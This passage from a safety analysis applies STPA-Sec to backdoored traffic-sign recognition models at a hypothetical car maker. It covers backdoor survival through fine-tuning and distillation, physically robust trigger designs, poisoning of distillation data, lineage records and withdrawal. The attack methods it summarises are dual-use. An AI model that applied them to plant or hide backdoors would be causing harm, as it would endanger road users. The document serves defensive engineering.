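Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning in models that control machines. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) placed them in the parts of a robot-control model that fine-tuning changes least. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded in 79.8% of real-world robot tasks.

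A car maker may also need a smaller model that runs on the car's computer. It can make one by distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the outputs of a large teacher. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) found that backdoors passed from teacher to student even when the student had a different architecture. On a standard set of small images, the attack's success rate in the students ranged from 61% to 99.9%, depending on the student and the distillation method.

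They also found that the trigger from an earlier distillation study made clean models give the attacker's answer for 85% to 97% of these images. Without a clean model for comparison, like the one in the BadNets experiment, a researcher could mistake the effect of such a trigger for a surviving backdoor.

### A chain from download to injury

The following chain applies STPA-Sec to a hypothetical car maker. The BadNets experiment supports the possibility that a supplied model contains a backdoor, is retrained on clean data, scores normally in tests and still misreads photographs of road signs. The controllers' beliefs, the release and everything that happens on the road are added for this example.

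An attacker publishes a network for American road signs, and the car maker adapts it to another country's signs. Two UCAs connect development to the road:

- *The training engineer starts fine-tuning from a downloaded checkpoint when nobody has verified who trained it.* [H-1]
- *The driving software does not command braking when the car approaches a stop sign and another road user is crossing.* [H-4]

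H-4 is a car entering a junction when it should give way. H-1, the backdoor in the released model, links the UCAs and explains why the driving software has a false process model. Qi and colleagues similarly connected a car's missing brake signal to its developer, but their case involved no attacker.

| Step | Controller | Mistaken belief | Missing feedback | Constraint that would break the chain |
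|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply, month 0 | Model hub | The upload matches its description | Evidence of who trained it, and on what | Mark the origin as unverified until the publisher documents it |
| Download, month 2 | Training engineer | A popular network with good scores is safe | A signed training record | Use only weights of verified origin |
| Fine-tuning, month 3 | Training engineer | Clean local photographs will overwrite anything harmful | The survival rate of a harmless test backdoor | Do not count fine-tuning as a safeguard |
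| Validation, month 5 | Evaluation team | Accuracy on clean signs predicts accuracy on all signs | Results on marked signs from a network of different origin | Compare both networks on signs with stickers and dirt |
| Release, month 8 | Deployment lead | The approved score covers inherited behaviour | The history of the base weights | Do not release a car that relies on one network to recognise a stop |
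| Trigger on the road, month 36 | Sign-recognition program | The stop sign is a speed-limit sign | A second reading from an independent source | Report a conflict when the map shows a stop sign |
| Missed braking, seconds later | Driving software | The car may enter the junction | The conflict between map and camera | Slow down until the conflict is resolved |
| Injury | Person in the driver's seat | The car will stop by itself | A warning early enough to act on | Warn the driver while the car can still stop |

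The validation constraint is the least dependable. A team that happened to test yellow notes could have found the 11-point difference in the Swedish network, but the same team could easily miss a rarer trigger. The three constraints that apply on the road do not depend on anyone finding the backdoor. They also help when a sign is dirty or hidden by a branch, so a car maker has other reasons to pay for them.

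These constraints also have drawbacks. Maps go out of date, and a car that slows down at every mismatch could surprise the driver behind it. Designers would have to decide how strong the evidence must be and how sharply the car may brake.

### Barriers on the road

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that designers of self-driving cars must already handle stop signs that are missing or have blown over. A misread stop sign therefore need not cause a collision. Research on adversarial stickers, which fool a network trained without tampering, shows how much the rest of the car can affect the outcome.

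*SoK* (2022) tested stop-sign attacks in simulated drives and found that they had little effect on driving, mainly because of tracking software, which follows an object from one camera frame to the next. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) likewise found that none of the representative earlier attacks caused effects such as traffic violations. But the violation rate rose by around 70% when the researchers redesigned the attack to account for the car's motion and software, so a barrier that stops a careless attacker may fail against one who has studied it.

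Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle across four commercial car models, and 28 had no effect. Once the cars' sign-recognition systems recognise a sign, they store its type and position until the car has passed it, which the researchers think is one important reason most of the attacks failed.

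An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from such a system must succeed every time the car could recognise it. Suppose the trigger works 90% of the time, as in the original BadNets network, and the car has ten independent chances to read the sign correctly. The attack would succeed all ten times in about 35% of approaches (0.9^10). Successive camera frames look alike, so the chances are not independent and the true figure would probably be higher.

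The same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because one false reading is enough. When an attacker tries to make a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign, the car may store the false speed limit after one error, but it will also store the stop sign after one correct reading.

Sticker attacks on untampered networks only partly show how backdoors will behave, because a backdoor attacker has also trained the network to respond to the trigger. The trigger must still work outdoors. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that earlier backdoors worked poorly under physical conditions. Its method varies the trigger's size to imitate distance and trains the network on difficult physical distortions. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink to make the trigger less conspicuous than a yellow note.

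*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cautions that researchers often conjecture that arbitrary errors caused by an attack will make the whole system fail, without aiming at a particular failure. The Swedish network, for example, made more mistakes, but not necessarily dangerous ones.

### Conditions for a loss

The injury in the hypothetical chain requires six conditions:

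- **Insertion (I):** an attacker puts a backdoor into the checkpoint.
- **Survival (S):** the backdoor still works after the car maker's training.
- **Missed detection (M):** the evaluation team does not find it.
- **Release (R):** the car maker puts the model on the road.
- **Trigger (T):** a car meets the trigger where a wrong reading is dangerous.
- **No effective barrier (N):** neither the rest of the car nor a person prevents the injury.

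STPA does not require probabilities, but writing the conditions as a product shows how they depend on one another:

P(loss) = P(I) × P(S | I) × P(M | I, S) × P(R | I, S, M) × P(T | I, S, M, R) × P(N | I, S, M, R, T)

The vertical bar means "given that". With the invented values 0.001, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the result for one car model is one in a million.

Each value must be the probability given that the earlier conditions have been met. A team whose tests miss only 5% of ordinary faults cannot use 0.05 for missed detection, because the attacker has designed this fault to pass tests. The attacker can also make the trigger more likely, for example by putting a sticker at a busy junction once the car is on sale. If that raises P(T) from 0.1 to 1, the loss becomes ten times as likely.

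### Many products, one checkpoint

The calculation for one car model does not show the larger danger that arises if several companies start from the same checkpoint. Multiplying the first four invented values gives 0.0002, the probability that a released model contains a working backdoor. If 20 car models each start from a different, independent checkpoint, the probability that at least two contain a working backdoor is about 1 in 130,000.

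If all 20 car models start from the same checkpoint, the probability that at least two are affected is about 1 in 1,100. The checkpoint has a 0.001 chance of containing a backdoor. If it does, each car model has a 0.2 chance of inheriting the backdoor and going on sale without tests detecting it. The expected number of affected car models is 0.004 whether they share a checkpoint or start from separate ones. Sharing makes it far more likely that many fail together, and the same sticker could then work on all of them.

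Even this calculation treats the 20 companies' training and testing as independent. Companies that follow the same tutorial and use the same test photographs would have more similar results than the calculation assumes. But products that share an image model are not all at equal risk, because the attack by Jin and colleagues depends on the user's task. A backdoor for road signs might disappear when another company adapts the same model to parking cameras.

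Shared origins also weaken the safeguards inside a single car. A second sign-recognition network is not an independent check if both networks descend from the same checkpoint, even when their suppliers, file formats and hashes differ. Gu and colleagues noted that scripts could convert models from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection at the time, for at least six other frameworks. The deployment lead therefore needs to know the ancestry of both networks before counting them as separate safeguards.

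### Years between the attack and the loss

The attacker needs access only once, but the backdoor remains for as long as companies use the weights or models derived from them. Yao and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant a backdoor for a target that becomes valuable only months or years later. In the hypothetical chain, 34 months pass between the download and the injury.

During that time the engineer who chose the checkpoint may leave, and the company may delete old training logs to save space. The people who remain know the model by its internal name and believe that the company built it. The release decision may have seemed sound because nobody had yet reported the publisher. Process models that were reasonable in month 8 can be wrong by month 36 if no new feedback reaches the people who hold them.

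Records can also go wrong without an attacker. When Gu and colleagues checked the Caffe Model Zoo, they found a popular model whose published hash did not match its file. They suspected its publisher had updated the model and forgotten to change the hash. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries listed no hash. After a crash, an investigator checking such an entry could not easily tell whether the current file was the one a company had downloaded.

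The attack is likely to be discovered late, because the first indication may be an accident that looks like an ordinary recognition error. Rain or a passer-by may have removed the sticker before anyone inspects the junction. To preserve evidence, the car maker could have the car store the camera images and the exact model version whenever it misses a stop. The car maker would have to limit how long it keeps the images, since they also show people and number plates.

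One constraint for this period is that *the release manager must keep each model's training history for as long as any product uses the model or its descendants*. For a car, that could mean many years after production ends. The company should also store the original checkpoint, because investigators would need it to find where the backdoor came from and a hub may delete its copy.

### Lineage and withdrawal

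Suppose that researchers expose the American checkpoint in month 40. The car maker now faces another unsafe control action:

*The deployment lead leaves a model in service after someone has found a backdoor in a checkpoint from which it descends.* [H-1]

The deployment lead may have read the report and still believe it does not concern the company. Searching the company's products for the checkpoint's hash would find nothing, because a single training step changes the file. The missing feedback is a lineage record, which shows what each model came from.

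The release manager could record the parent of each model and file. In this example, the company fine-tunes checkpoint A to make model B, distils B into a smaller model C, and converts C into file D for the car's computer. The record lists C as the parent of D, B as the parent of C, and A as the parent of B. When a report about A arrives, a program follows these links from parent to child and lists every descendant of A, with the products that contain it.

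A record of starting weights alone would miss model C, which started with random weights and learned from B's outputs. The record must also include teachers, models that supplied labels, and models merged into the result. It must cover models from other companies too. If a supplier delivers only file D, the contract should require it either to disclose D's ancestors or to monitor reports about them and notify the car maker.

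Rismani and colleagues list traceable accountability, a chain from a harm to the people who can reduce it, among the benefits of their guideline. A lineage record could supply part of that chain by identifying the models involved, but the company must also name who decides whether to withdraw them and who can reach the cars.

Withdrawing the model is not always safe. If the car maker replaces it with last year's model, that model may also descend from A and may contain the same backdoor. Switching off sign recognition removes the backdoor's effect, but it also removes a function that drivers may have come to rely on. The change should happen while the car is parked, and the car must tell the driver about it. If the car has an independent way to recognise junctions, the deployment lead can use that until a clean model is ready.

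Some descendants will be harmless. If researchers have published the trigger, the evaluation team can test each descendant with it and withdraw the worst first. But a model that doesn't respond to the published trigger may respond to another one. The cautious course is to replace every descendant eventually, which could be very expensive if most of a company's products are built on one checkpoint.

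### The return path through retraining

Replacing the weights may leave the backdoor's effects in the company's data. Qi and colleagues describe the life of a machine-learning model as a spiral, in which developers use data from operation to train new models. In a car company, vehicles might send back photographs of road signs, and the current model might label them because people could not label them all.

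If the current model contains the backdoor, it labels photographs of stop signs that carry the trigger as speed-limit signs. The data team adds these photographs and their labels to the next training set, and a new model can learn the same error even if it starts from clean weights. The lineage record should therefore list the datasets that a withdrawn model labelled, so that the company can relabel them.

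Labelling data with a clean model does not fully solve the problem. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) considers a student model that learns from a clean teacher. The attacker adds images that contain a trigger and have been altered so that the teacher gives the wrong answer. The student learns to associate the trigger with that answer, while the teacher remains unaffected.

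An attacker could try the same thing on the road by altering several real signs and waiting for cars to photograph them, but this is speculative. Ma placed the images directly in the dataset, and the alterations might not work when light, distance and angle vary. A company might also collect too few photographs of the altered signs to affect training.

Attacks through training data are older than today's vision models. Gu and colleagues recount an attack on Autograph, a program that learned to recognise malicious network traffic and updated itself while in use. Attackers could send it traffic that led it to treat harmless messages as malicious. They needed no access to its developers, because the program trained on traffic it received during ordinary operation.

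For the car maker, the unsafe control action is:

*The data team admits road photographs to the training set when the only check on their labels is a model.* [H-1]

The data team may trust photographs from its own cars because no outsider handled the files. The team is right about the files, but outsiders had access to the junctions that the cars photographed. The missing feedback is an independent judgement of what each sign says.

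People cannot check every photograph, but they can start with those where the label conflicts with the map or with the prediction of a model of different ancestry. The data team should also limit how many photographs it accepts from one place, since an attacker with a few stickers can affect only a few junctions. This limit would help less against someone who put stickers on signs across a whole city, and it could exclude useful examples of difficult junctions.

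The company should store photographs from suspected attacks separately, not throw them away. Once a person has corrected the labels on the stop signs with stickers, the evaluation team can keep some of the photographs to test future models, and the training engineer can use the rest to teach the next model to ignore the sticker.
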